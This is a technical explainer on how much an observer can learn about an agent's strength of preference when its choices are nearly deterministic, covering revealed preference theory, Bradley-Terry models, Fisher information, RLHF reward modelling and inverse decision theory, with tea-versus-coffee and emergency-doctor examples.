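# What near-deterministic choices reveal about an agent's preferences

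## Preferences, choices and noise

Preference inference means working out what an agent values from what it does. Economists infer shoppers' tastes from their purchases. Computer scientists infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, a task they call inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and some researchers now ask similar questions about language models. Most of this work represents values with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the agent likes better.

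When an agent chooses very consistently, it is harder to infer how strongly it prefers one option to another. Suppose an agent can have tea or coffee on each of a thousand mornings and takes tea every time. An observer can confidently predict the next morning's choice and, assuming the agent tends to choose what it likes, can rank tea above coffee. This is ordinal information, meaning which of two options the agent prefers but not by how much. The observer can't tell whether the agent would give up only a biscuit for its tea or as much as a week's wages, because the choices would look the same whether the difference in utility between the two drinks, the utility gap Δ, were huge or tiny. The choices therefore provide almost no cardinal information, meaning how large utility gaps are relative to one another.

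An agent's policy is the rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The tea drinker's policy is near-deterministic because it gives one option almost all the probability. An agent that chooses coffee once in five thousand mornings would usually go a thousand mornings without choosing it, but most of what an observer could learn about Δ comes from those rare lapses.

### Revealed preference

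In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer choice that started from purchases. He wrote that economists had already stopped assuming utility could be measured cardinally, but that their theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, draws on Samuelson's writings of 1936 to 1940 to dispute many readers' view that the article was a behaviourist's attempt to abolish utility. He finds that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson favoured ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much more one is preferred to another.

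A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the bundle bought. Samuelson's weak axiom forbids the shopper from revealing the opposite preference on another occasion, and Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 extends the ban to longer cycles. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that both men assumed an observer who knows the whole demand function, that is, what the shopper would buy at any prices. Real observers have only a finite list of purchases, a case Sydney Afriat took up in 1967.

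Afriat's theorem concerns chains of purchases in which the shopper bought each bundle when the next one in the chain was affordable. The data are consistent if no such chain ends in a bundle that the shopper bought when the first bundle was strictly cheaper. The theorem states that a finite set of purchases is consistent in this sense if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function fits it, so that every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. (Concave means that a blend of two bundles is worth at least the matching blend of their utilities.) To build the function, one looks for a number u for each purchase, standing for its utility, and a positive number m, standing for the value of a little extra money on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

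u_s ≤ u_t + m_t × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices).

A bundle that was unaffordable on occasion t may therefore be better than the one bought, but by no more than its extra cost times m_t. A bundle that was cheaper must be worse by at least the saving times m_t. Checking whether such numbers exist is a routine linear programming problem.

The theorem needs its restrictions on utility. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that without any restrictions, a constant utility function fits every set of purchases, because a shopper who is indifferent to everything may buy anything. Under that utility function, the tea drinker has a habit but no preference. To rule this out, an observer must assume that the agent always has some use for more, and must see it take tea when coffee was strictly cheaper.

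Even with the restrictions in place, the numbers are far from unique. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, work through a shopper who makes three purchases of two goods:

| Purchase | Bundle bought | Prices | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
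| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The shopper chose bundle 1 when the other two were also affordable, and bundle 2 when bundle 3 was also affordable. Polisson and Renou suppose the ranking 1, 2, 3 and construct the utilities 3/4, 1/2 and 0, which satisfy Afriat's inequalities. The utilities 0.51, 0.5 and 0 also satisfy them. The gap between the top two bundles is half the gap between the bottom two in the first set and a fiftieth of it in the second, and the shopper's choices give no evidence for one set over the other.

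If the utility function is concave, the upper gap in this example cannot exceed the lower one. This cardinal information comes from the assumption of concavity rather than from the choices, and without that assumption bundle 1 could have a utility of 1,000. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that purchases at fixed prices can never test concavity, since any data that fit some utility function for a shopper who always wants more also fit a concave one.

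If f is any strictly increasing function, then f(U(x)) is larger than f(U(y)) exactly when U(x) is larger than U(y). The same option therefore has the highest utility in every menu, and U and f(U) fit exactly the same choices. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, for example, utilities of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee fit as well as 1,000 and 1. This holds for choices between certain outcomes. Choices between lotteries narrow the set of utility functions that fit, because an average of utilities depends on how the utilities are spaced.

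### Choice with noise

Unlike Afriat's shopper, real people slip when they choose, and psychologists found a use for these slips before economists did. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the felt strength of each option varies from moment to moment around a typical value, with normally distributed noise, and that people pick whichever option is stronger at the time. This is a random utility model, in which the agent picks the option with the highest utility after noise is added. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, later started from the choice probabilities themselves, taking as an axiom that the odds of choosing tea over coffee stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak to make the idea practical for empirical work.

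Much of machine learning uses a version named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(i) = exp(β u_i) / Σ_j exp(β u_j).

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how sharply choices follow value. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several justifications for the formula, including that it satisfies Luce's axiom and that it is the most random distribution compatible with certain observed features of behaviour.

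For two options the formula follows from random utility in a few steps. Add to each utility an independent noise term of size 1/β, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The agent takes tea when u_tea + ε_tea/β exceeds u_coffee + ε_coffee/β, which is to say when ε_coffee − ε_tea is less than βΔ. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, so

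P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of tea is βΔ. For pairs of options statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model.

Noisy choices can reveal the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between options, whereas perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of the options. Suppose an agent takes tea over coffee nine times in ten, which gives odds of 9 to 1, and coffee over water three times in four, which gives odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is twice the logarithm of 3, so the tea–coffee gap is twice the coffee–water gap, provided that β is the same for both pairs. The model also makes the testable prediction that the agent will choose tea over water at odds of 27 to 1.

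### The confounding of β with the scale of utility

The formula for two options depends on β and the utility gap Δ only through their product. An agent that takes tea with probability 0.999 has a βΔ of about 6.9, which could come from a gap of 6.9 and a β of 1, or a gap of 0.069 and a β of 100. So an agent that almost always chooses tea may prefer it strongly, or may prefer it only slightly and have very little noise. More generally, multiplying every utility by a hundred and dividing β by a hundred leaves every choice probability on every menu unchanged.

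A quantity is identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data of the stated kind would determine it uniquely. Choices identify the product βΔ, but not β or Δ separately. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a general test that groups together all settings of the unknowns that can be transformed into one another while leaving the whole model intact. If a quantity varies within such a group, no amount of data can determine it.

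Researchers usually deal with this by fixing β at 1, which is harmless as long as people remember that it is a choice of unit. Gao compares percentage changes in utility to percentage changes in temperature. A day that warms from 1°C to 11°C gets 1,000% hotter in Celsius, 53% hotter in Fahrenheit and 3.6% hotter in kelvin. Ratios between gaps stay the same when the unit and zero point change, which is why the comparison of tea, coffee and water worked.

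Gao counts the shape of the noise as a real assumption. It matters little for the wavering drinker, where Thurstone's normal noise puts the ratio of the two gaps at 1.9 and logistic noise puts it at 2. For a sharp chooser whose probabilities on two pairs are 0.999999 and 0.999, logistic noise still gives 2, but normal noise gives about 1.5. The gaps of a near-deterministic agent depend on the far tails of the noise, where an observer has the least chance of checking the assumed shape.

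The same issue arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and a program fits a reward function to their comparisons. Standard practice treats β as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that β is usually set to 1, and that estimating it requires a calibration reward function because choices alone do not identify it. If researchers already know Δ for some pairs, they can estimate β from how often people err on those pairs.

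If people never err, even this check on β is lost. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) contains a short proof that if a person's choices are optimal, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β the researcher assumes, however wrong. This means that no other reward function makes the observed choices more probable under that β. Others may fit just as well, though, and at β = 0 every reward function does.

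Even the ranking depends on the assumption that β is positive. An agent that dislikes tea and reliably picks the option it likes less would make the same choices on those thousand mornings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out such anti-rational agents. They also object that human errors are often systematic. People misjudge small probabilities and respond to how a question is framed, and no value of β describes these errors. Both objections are sound, but the second applies more to people than to the tea drinker, whose choices are hard to interpret because they show no errors.

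### Unlimited data and finite data

A quantity is identifiable if an observer could learn it with unlimited data. How much data the observer needs is a separate question, and the two are easy to confuse when choices are nearly deterministic. Suppose βΔ is 7 for tea against coffee and 14 for coffee against water. Both numbers and their ratio are identifiable. But the agent slips about once in 1,100 choices between tea and coffee, and about once in 1.2 million between coffee and water. After a thousand choices from each pair, the observer may well have seen no slips, and would then have no grounds for thinking the gaps differ.

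Mutual information is one measure of what an observation is worth. It is the average number of bits that the observation removes from the learner's uncertainty. For an unknown θ and an observation Y,

I(θ; Y) = H(θ) − H(θ | Y), where H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

H(θ) is the learner's uncertainty before seeing the choice, and H(θ | Y) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. A learner who has no idea which drink the agent prefers, but knows that it picks its favourite with probability 0.999, starts with one bit of uncertainty. A single choice removes 0.99 bits of it on average. A second learner knows that the agent prefers tea and thinks βΔ is equally likely to be 7 or 14. This learner also starts with one bit of uncertainty, but a single choice removes only about 0.00045 bits on average. In these examples, a choice gives about two thousand times as much information about the ranking as about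 the gap.

Fisher information does a similar job without prior probabilities. It measures how much one observation narrows the estimate of a quantity, by asking how steeply the probability of the observation changes as the quantity changes:

I(θ) = E[(∂ log P(Y | θ) / ∂θ)²].

With n independent observations, no unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below 1/(n × I(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information from one observation. For a single pair of options, the Fisher information about Δ shrinks towards zero as choices become nearly deterministic, so the n required grows very large. The confounding of β with Δ is a worse problem. If one rises and the other falls so that their product stays fixed, the probability of every observation is unchanged, so the information in that direction is exactly zero. More observations will eventually include enough of the rare choices of the less preferred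 option, but they will not separate β from Δ. That requires another kind of evidence, such as a pair whose gap is already known.

### Sharp policies and low sampling temperatures

Language models provide one more way to get a near-deterministic record. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called a logit. To produce text, software divides the logits by the sampling temperature, T, converts them into probabilities with the same exponential formula as before, and draws a token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that when a model must answer with a single token, such as A or B, this procedure is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as utilities and T as the size of the noise.

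Suppose a model's logit for A is 0.5 above its logit for B. The model answers A 62% of the time at T = 1 and 99.995% of the time at T = 0.05. Another model, with a logit gap of 10, answers A 99.995% of the time at T = 1. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell the first model at T = 0.05 from the second at T = 1, yet only the second has a sharp policy in any interesting sense. The first looks sharp because of its temperature setting. As T approaches zero, the answers show only which logit is highest, as Buchanan and Foster note. Lowering the temperature does not change the logits, however, so a researcher with access to them can still measure the gap.

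That is an advantage over the tea drinker, whose noise nobody can increase, but it does not settle the scale of utility. Buchanan and Foster treat each logit as an unknown positive constant κ times a utility, plus a term shared by every option in the prompt. The model's β is therefore κ/T, and someone who knows T still does not know κ. If κ is the same from one prompt to the next, as Buchanan and Foster assume, the ratios between utility gaps can be calculated from the logits without waiting for slips.

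## One pair of options, chosen the same way every time

Setting β to 1 turns the utility gap Δ between tea and coffee into the logarithm of the odds of tea, in units called logits. The Fisher information that one choice carries about Δ then follows in a few lines. Let p be the probability of tea, and let Y be 1 if the agent takes tea and 0 if it takes coffee. The logarithm of the probability of the observed choice is

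Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p).

As Δ grows, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic curve, so the expression above changes at the rate Y − p. Fisher information is the average square of that rate:

I(Δ) = E[(Y − p)²] = p(1 − p).

This is largest when the agent is equally likely to take either drink. For the opposite case, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Since the variance of an estimate from n comparisons is at best 1/(n × I(Δ)), a standard error of 0.5 takes 4/I(Δ) comparisons:

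| Gap Δ (logits) | Chance of choosing the favourite | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 226 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 11,900 |

For a near-deterministic agent, p is close to 1, so the information per choice is almost exactly 1 − p, the chance of a slip. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about four slips, however many choices that requires. A fraction p of the information comes from the slips, the mornings when the agent has coffee, so at a gap of 8, 99.97% of the information comes from 0.03% of the mornings.

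Even 11,900 comparisons may not be enough at a gap of 8. The standard error is a large-sample approximation, and an agent with this gap has about a 2% chance of choosing the preferred option on all 11,900 mornings. If that happens, the usual estimate of the gap is infinite.

### Why the estimate runs to infinity

Suppose an agent takes tea on 20 mornings out of 20. The probability of this record is p²⁰, which is below 5% whenever p is below 0.861, or the gap Δ is below about 1.8 logits. An observer can therefore be 95% confident that the gap is larger than 1.8. This method gives no upper limit, because a larger gap always makes the record more probable. The probability is 87% for a gap of 5 and 99.9% for a gap of 10. A thousand teas in a row would raise the lower limit to 5.8, and raising it by each further logit would take about 2.7 times as many mornings.

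When the agent chooses tea all 20 times, the log-likelihood is −20 log(1 + exp(−Δ)). This rises towards zero as the gap Δ grows but never reaches it, so Δ has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. An iterative optimizer will keep increasing Δ until it hits its iteration limit.

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. worked out when the estimates are finite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain his condition using sports teams: the estimates are finite if and only if the teams cannot be split into two groups so that one group won every game against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition, in which an arrow runs from each option to every option it has beaten at least once, and it must be possible to get from any option to any other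 by following the arrows. With only two options, each must have won at least once.

With three or more options, the judgements of one pair can be unanimous and the estimated gap between them still finite. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) gives an example with three options, such as versions of an image, and 30 judgements of each pair. The third option beat the first 30 times out of 30, which on its own would imply an infinite gap. But the second beat the first 27 to 3, and the third beat the second 23 to 7, so a chain of wins leads from each option to every other and the estimate is finite. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those two results put the gap between the third and first at log 9 + log(23/7), or about 3.4 logits. A pair with that gap would produce a 30–0 result 37% of the time, so the unanimous result fits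 well with the other two.

When the arrows do not connect all the options, some fitted probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. Butler and Whelan note that for options that never lose to anything ranked below them, the scores are arbitrary and only their order matters. Ford's condition can be checked only after the comparisons have been made, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes earlier work on when it is likely to hold. One result, for experiments that compare every pair, requires enough comparisons and a small range of scores. A near-deterministic agent's scores range too widely to meet this requirement, unless some of its options have similar scores.

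### Estimates that come from the prior

Unanimous pairs are common in small experiments, and the obvious ways of handling them all distort the results. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 experiments with known true distances between the options. Keeping the unanimous pairs made the estimated distances too large on average, and dropping them made the estimates too small. Capping the distances, another common fix, also introduces bias. They reduced the bias by adding a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which distances are plausible.

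Maximum likelihood also has an implicit prior. It treats all scores as equally likely, however large, which puts almost all the weight on enormous ones. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) explains this and suggests assuming instead that an option's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary games against that opponent for each option, one won and one lost. Ford's condition then always holds, so the estimates are finite.

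If coffee is the average opponent, the record of 20 teas becomes 21 teas and one coffee, and the estimated gap is log 21, or about 3.0 logits. An observer who added only a tenth of a morning of each drink would get log 201, or about 5.3. As long as the agent never takes coffee, more data will not make the choice of prior matter less, as they usually would. After a thousand teas, the two estimates are 6.9 and 9.2, still about 2.3 logits apart.

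*Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that the estimate also depends on which quantity the observer chooses to estimate. With Newman's prior and 20 teas, the most probable value of Δ is 3.0, but the most probable odds are 10 to 1, which correspond to a Δ of 2.3. The two differ because converting Δ to odds stretches the scale unevenly, which moves the peak of the probability distribution. Reporting a range avoids this problem. The same prior and data give a 95% range from about 1.65 to 6.7 logits, but only the lower end reflects the agent's behaviour, since the range would have no upper end without the prior. A penalty on large scores similarly limits the estimate when researchers train a model on unanimous labels.

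### First answers and repeats

A sharp agent's first choice is still informative. If a learner has no idea which drink the agent prefers but knows that it always picks its favourite, the first choice provides 1 bit about the ordering, the most that any choice between two options can provide. If the agent instead picks its favourite 75% of the time, the first choice provides only 0.19 bits.

On the second morning, the learner already knows what the deterministic agent will choose, so that choice provides no new information. The 75% agent's second choice provides another 0.14 bits about the ordering.

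Repeats by a sharp agent are somewhat useful to a learner who is unsure how reliable the agent is. Twenty identical answers are good evidence that βΔ is above 1.8. But once the learner is confident that the agent is deterministic, it is better to ask about a new pair.

Ten options make 45 pairs and can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders (10!, leaving out ties). A learner who considers every order equally likely has log₂(10!) = 21.8 bits of uncertainty. A deterministic agent's choices can never provide more than this in total, even if the learner asks about all 45 pairs a thousand times. At one bit per answer, the learner needs at least 22 answers to be sure of the order. All of this information is ordinal if the options are sure things rather than gambles.

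For some purposes, the order of the options is enough. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model that picks the best of several answers from a language model only has to get their order right. An agent that must weigh a large loss on one question against small gains on several others also needs the sizes of the gaps between options.

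### Small errors in sharp probabilities

Even the order of two options can be hard to recover if the observer never sees them compared directly. Suppose the observer learns how often an agent takes tea over water and water over coffee, and must predict the agent's choice between tea and coffee. In a Bradley-Terry model, the utility gap between tea and coffee is the sum of the other two gaps, so the first two probabilities determine the third.

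*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that, for any number M, the predicted third probability can change more than M times as fast as the learned first probability. This happens when the first probability is close enough to 0 or 1 and the other utility gap nearly cancels the gap behind the first probability. The theorem covers any model in which the probability of a choice is a smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing function of the utility gap, running from 0 to 1.

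The Bradley-Terry model shows why. If q is the learned probability and r is the predicted one, r changes with q at the rate

r(1 − r) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is the Fisher information of the learned comparison, so the predictions are most fragile where the data say least about the gap.

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, restated with drinks, the agent takes tea over water 99% of the time and water over coffee 2% of the time. Two models learn the second probability exactly but miss the first by 1% in opposite directions, learning 0.9801 and 0.9999. The first model predicts that the agent will take tea over coffee with probability 0.50. Xu and Kankanhalli give the second model's prediction as about 0.96, but their formula gives 0.995, so the effect is larger than they report.

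Both drinks almost always beat water, so the comparison between them depends on the difference between two large gaps. The coffee–water gap is 3.9 logits. The tea–water gap is also 3.9 in the first model, but 9.2 in the second. A thousand choices between tea and water would easily distinguish the models, since the first predicts about 20 slips and the second predicts 0.1. But if both gaps were above 9, a thousand choices from each pair would usually contain no slips, and the observer would not know whether the agent preferred coffee or tea.

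Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether language models behave this way. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds, leaving out one of the three pairs. In the training data, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and they varied how often the second beat the third in steps of 5 percentage points. Some of the trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Not all of the swings occurred where the theory predicted. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest this may be due to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training. The experiment therefore shows that such jumps happen, but only partly supports the theory's explanation of them.

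### Measuring a large gap in small steps

Intermediate options can make a large gap much easier to measure. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise researchers who already know the likely order of their options, such as images at different levels of compression, to compare only neighbours, which should be similar enough that people sometimes confuse them. The researchers can then add up the small gaps to estimate the large one.

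The errors add up as well. If a chain has k equal links and the observer makes n comparisons on each, the variance of the total is k/(n × p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the favourite on a single link. For a total gap of 8 logits and a standard error of 0.5, this gives:

| Links | Gap per link (logits) | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11,900 |
| 2 | 4 | 906 |
| 4 | 2 | 610 |
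| 8 | 1 | 1,300 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 4,360 |

Adding a single intermediate option cuts the work by a factor of 13. Very short links are wasteful because each covers little of the distance. The best link length is about 2.4 logits, at which the agent chooses its favourite about 11 times in 12. Estimates from chains also depend less on the assumed shape of the noise, since they avoid the far tails.

The method assumes that gaps measured on different pairs add up. In terms of probabilities,

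logit P(A over C) = logit P(A over B) + logit P(B over C),

where logit P means log(P/(1 − P)). Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that this can fail even when the order of the options is perfectly consistent. (Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it makes the same assumption.) In one case of their example, player 1 beats each of the other two players 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 99% of the time. A chain through player 2 would imply that player 1 beats player 3 at odds of 121 to 1, when the true odds are about 1.2 to 1. Fitting Elo scores to all three pairs even ranks player 2 above player 1, who is favoured against everyone.

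An observer can check additivity on options two links apart. At a gap of 4 logits, the agent still chooses the less preferred option about once in 56 choices, which is often enough to measure the gap directly. Checking the full gap of 8 this way would take the thousands of comparisons that the chain was meant to avoid.

Chains also require an agent that chooses inconsistently between neighbouring options. Someone who always takes tea over coffee may sometimes pick one strength of tea and sometimes another. But if an agent never wavers on any pair, its choices reveal only the order of the options, and an observer would need other evidence, such as how long the agent takes to decide, to estimate how strong its preferences are.

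*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to training language models. If a model's new answers are repeatedly compared with those of a weak starting model, the new answers nearly always win, and the comparisons no longer distinguish good answers from excellent ones. For earlier algorithms, the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues instead replace the weaker model at intervals with the latest improved one.

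Their guarantee grows only as the seventh power of the reward range. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than the exponential only when the range exceeds about 21 logits, so the guarantee matters most for very large ranges. They also report an experiment that shows the underlying problem. One training method used pairs of answers from the current model, and the other paired the current model's answers with the starting model's. After the second round, the two trained models beat the starting model 86.95% and 86.83% of the time, but their average reward scores were −3.35 and −4.09. Win rates against such a weak opponent barely reflected the difference in reward.

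### Choosing which pairs to compare

When researchers cannot arrange their options in a chain beforehand, they can let a program choose the pairs as results come in. Shen and colleagues do this for reward models that score an answer as a weighted sum of its features. The information in a comparison is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer is chosen, multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between the two answers' features. This term is small for near-identical answers, and p(1 − p) is close to zero when one answer is much better than the other. With a single feature, the most informative pair again has a gap of about 2.4 logits.

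Their preferred method, D-optimal design, chooses a batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which reduces the joint uncertainty about all the weights. They compared eight methods using three language models and two datasets, with existing reward models in place of human judges. D-optimal design and a variant that accounts for earlier comparisons performed best and were the most stable. Other methods chose the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes or the largest predicted difference in reward. A related approach maximises the mutual information between the answers and the model's weights. It did less well in these tests, although it leads to the same D-optimal rule when the uncertainty about the weights is normally distributed.

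*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated judgements to study how to choose pairs when ranking students' work. At low to moderate noise, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise levels, choosing pairs expected to spread out the estimated abilities relative to their uncertainty worked better. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices, as careless judges might make, had little effect on the rankings.

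Both groups judged their methods mainly by how well they ranked the options or picked the best one. Their results are good evidence that selecting pairs carefully reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank the options, and researchers who survey language models' preferences select pairs for the same reason. The results are weaker evidence about utility gaps, because a method can rank every option correctly and still estimate the gaps badly.

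## A doctor who decides under uncertainty

An agent that always makes the same choice between guaranteed outcomes reveals only the order of its preferences. If its options are risky, an observer can learn more by seeing how its choices change with the odds. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. The patient's records and test results imply some probability q that the patient is having one, and the doctor always makes the same decision at the same q.

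The doctor can make two kinds of mistake. Let F be the cost of treating a patient who is not having a heart attack (a false positive), and M the cost of failing to treat one who is (a false negative), each compared with the right decision for that patient. Then

expected cost of treating = (1 − q) × F,

expected cost of not treating = q × M.

A doctor who minimises expected cost treats when q × M is at least (1 − q) × F, which happens when q reaches the threshold

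c = F / (F + M).

If missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, c is 1/10, and the doctor treats anyone with at least a 10% chance of a heart attack.

F is the utility gap between the two actions when the patient is healthy, and M is the gap when the patient is ill. Since M/F = (1 − c)/c, knowing c gives the ratio of the two gaps, which is cardinal information. The scale remains unknown, because doubling both gaps leaves c unchanged. Laidlaw and Russell fix the unit by setting F + M = 1, so that c equals F, the utility lost through a false positive.

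Doctors have long used this reasoning in the other direction. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derived the probabilities at which a doctor should test or treat from the benefits and risks of a treatment. Inverse decision theory infers the costs from the decisions. *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, by Swartz, Cox and colleagues, proposed using it to bound the relative costs in screening for precancerous changes of the cervix. Laidlaw and Russell added the first statistical analysis of how many decisions an observer needs.

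### Where the decisions switch

Suppose the doctor treats a patient with a 12% chance of a heart attack and sends home one with an 8% chance. The doctor's threshold for treatment must lie between the two, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack 7.3 to 11.5 times as bad as needless treatment. Observing another thousand patients at 12% would not narrow this range, but observing one at 10% would.

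The number of decisions the observer needs grows as Θ(1/(p_c ε)). Here ε is the largest error in c that the observer will accept, and p_c measures how common borderline patients are. At least a fraction p_c × ε of patients must have probabilities within ε above c, and at least the same fraction within ε below it. The symbol Θ means that this rate of growth is always enough and, in the worst case, necessary, apart from constant factors. More exactly, the estimate is within ε of c with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of patients m satisfies

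m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

The observer picks any threshold that fits all the decisions. This threshold is accurate enough if the sample includes at least one patient from the narrow strip just above c and one from the strip just below. The chance that m patients all miss a given strip is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is at most exp(−m p_c ε). When m satisfies the formula, this chance is at most δ/2 for each strip.

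If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and 369 patients are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the number rises to 3,689. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than log(1/(2δ))/(8 p_c ε) patients, which is 29 in the first case.

Halving the error takes twice as many patients, whereas halving the standard error of an average takes four times as many observations. The error shrinks faster here because the doctor is consistent, so an observer needs only one decision on each side of the threshold to know that it lies between them. If the doctor sometimes slipped, the observer would have to average over many decisions.

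A small error in c can produce a large error in the ratio M/F. If c is 0.5, an error of 0.01 either way leaves the ratio between 0.96 and 1.04. If c is 0.02, the same error leaves it anywhere from 32 to 99. Measuring very lopsided preferences therefore requires a much more precise estimate of c, and many patients with probabilities close to zero.

### When every case is clear

Now suppose a perfect test shows whether each patient is having a heart attack, so q is always 0 or 1. A doctor with a threshold of 0.01 and a doctor with a threshold of 0.99 would treat exactly the same patients. They disagree greatly about how bad each kind of mistake is, but this doesn't affect their choices because neither risks making a mistake.

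Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case, for any method of estimating c and any ε below 1/4, some value of c makes the estimate wrong by at least ε with probability at least 1/2, however many patients the observer sees. They give the example of a traveller whose perfectly accurate test for a dangerous disease is negative. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so an observer cannot learn from the decision how anyone weighs public health against individual freedom. People might well disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result.

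This result may seem surprising, since earlier IRL researchers expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer. Uncertainty makes the doctor's job harder, but it also forces the doctor to trade one kind of mistake against the other.

Uncertain cases help only if some fall near the threshold. Suppose a hospital sees many patients whose probability of a heart attack is below 5% and many above 30%, but none in between. If the doctor treats only the second group, the threshold could be anywhere in the gap, and the doctor could consider a missed heart attack anywhere from 2.3 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment.

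### The standard gamble

The doctor's decisions are choices between lotteries, which economists have used to measure utility since the 1940s. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximises the expected value of a utility function. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must be transitive. Its preferences must also be continuous, so that a small enough change in the odds does not reverse a strict preference. Mixing the same third lottery into two options must not change which one the agent prefers. The utility function is then unique apart from its zero point and its unit, so the agent's preferences determine the ratios between differences in utility.

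The standard gamble uses this theorem to measure utilities without requiring any noise in the agent's choices. Suppose an agent likes tea best, then coffee, then water, and we assign tea a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. We offer the agent a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise. The expected utility of the gamble is p, so the agent should switch from coffee to the gamble when p reaches the utility of coffee. If it switches at 1/3, coffee has a utility of 1/3, and the utility gap between tea and coffee is twice the gap between coffee and water.

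Squaring these utilities would not change any choice between guaranteed drinks, but it would lower the utility of coffee to 1/9. An agent with the squared utilities would then take a gamble with a 20% chance of tea, which the real agent refuses.

The noisy drinker's odds of 9 to 1 and 3 to 1 gave the same ratio as the gamble, even though the odds measure how often noise reverses a choice and the gamble measures what risk the agent will accept. An agent could satisfy the axioms for lotteries and still have noise that gives a different ratio, so we should test whether the two ratios agree.

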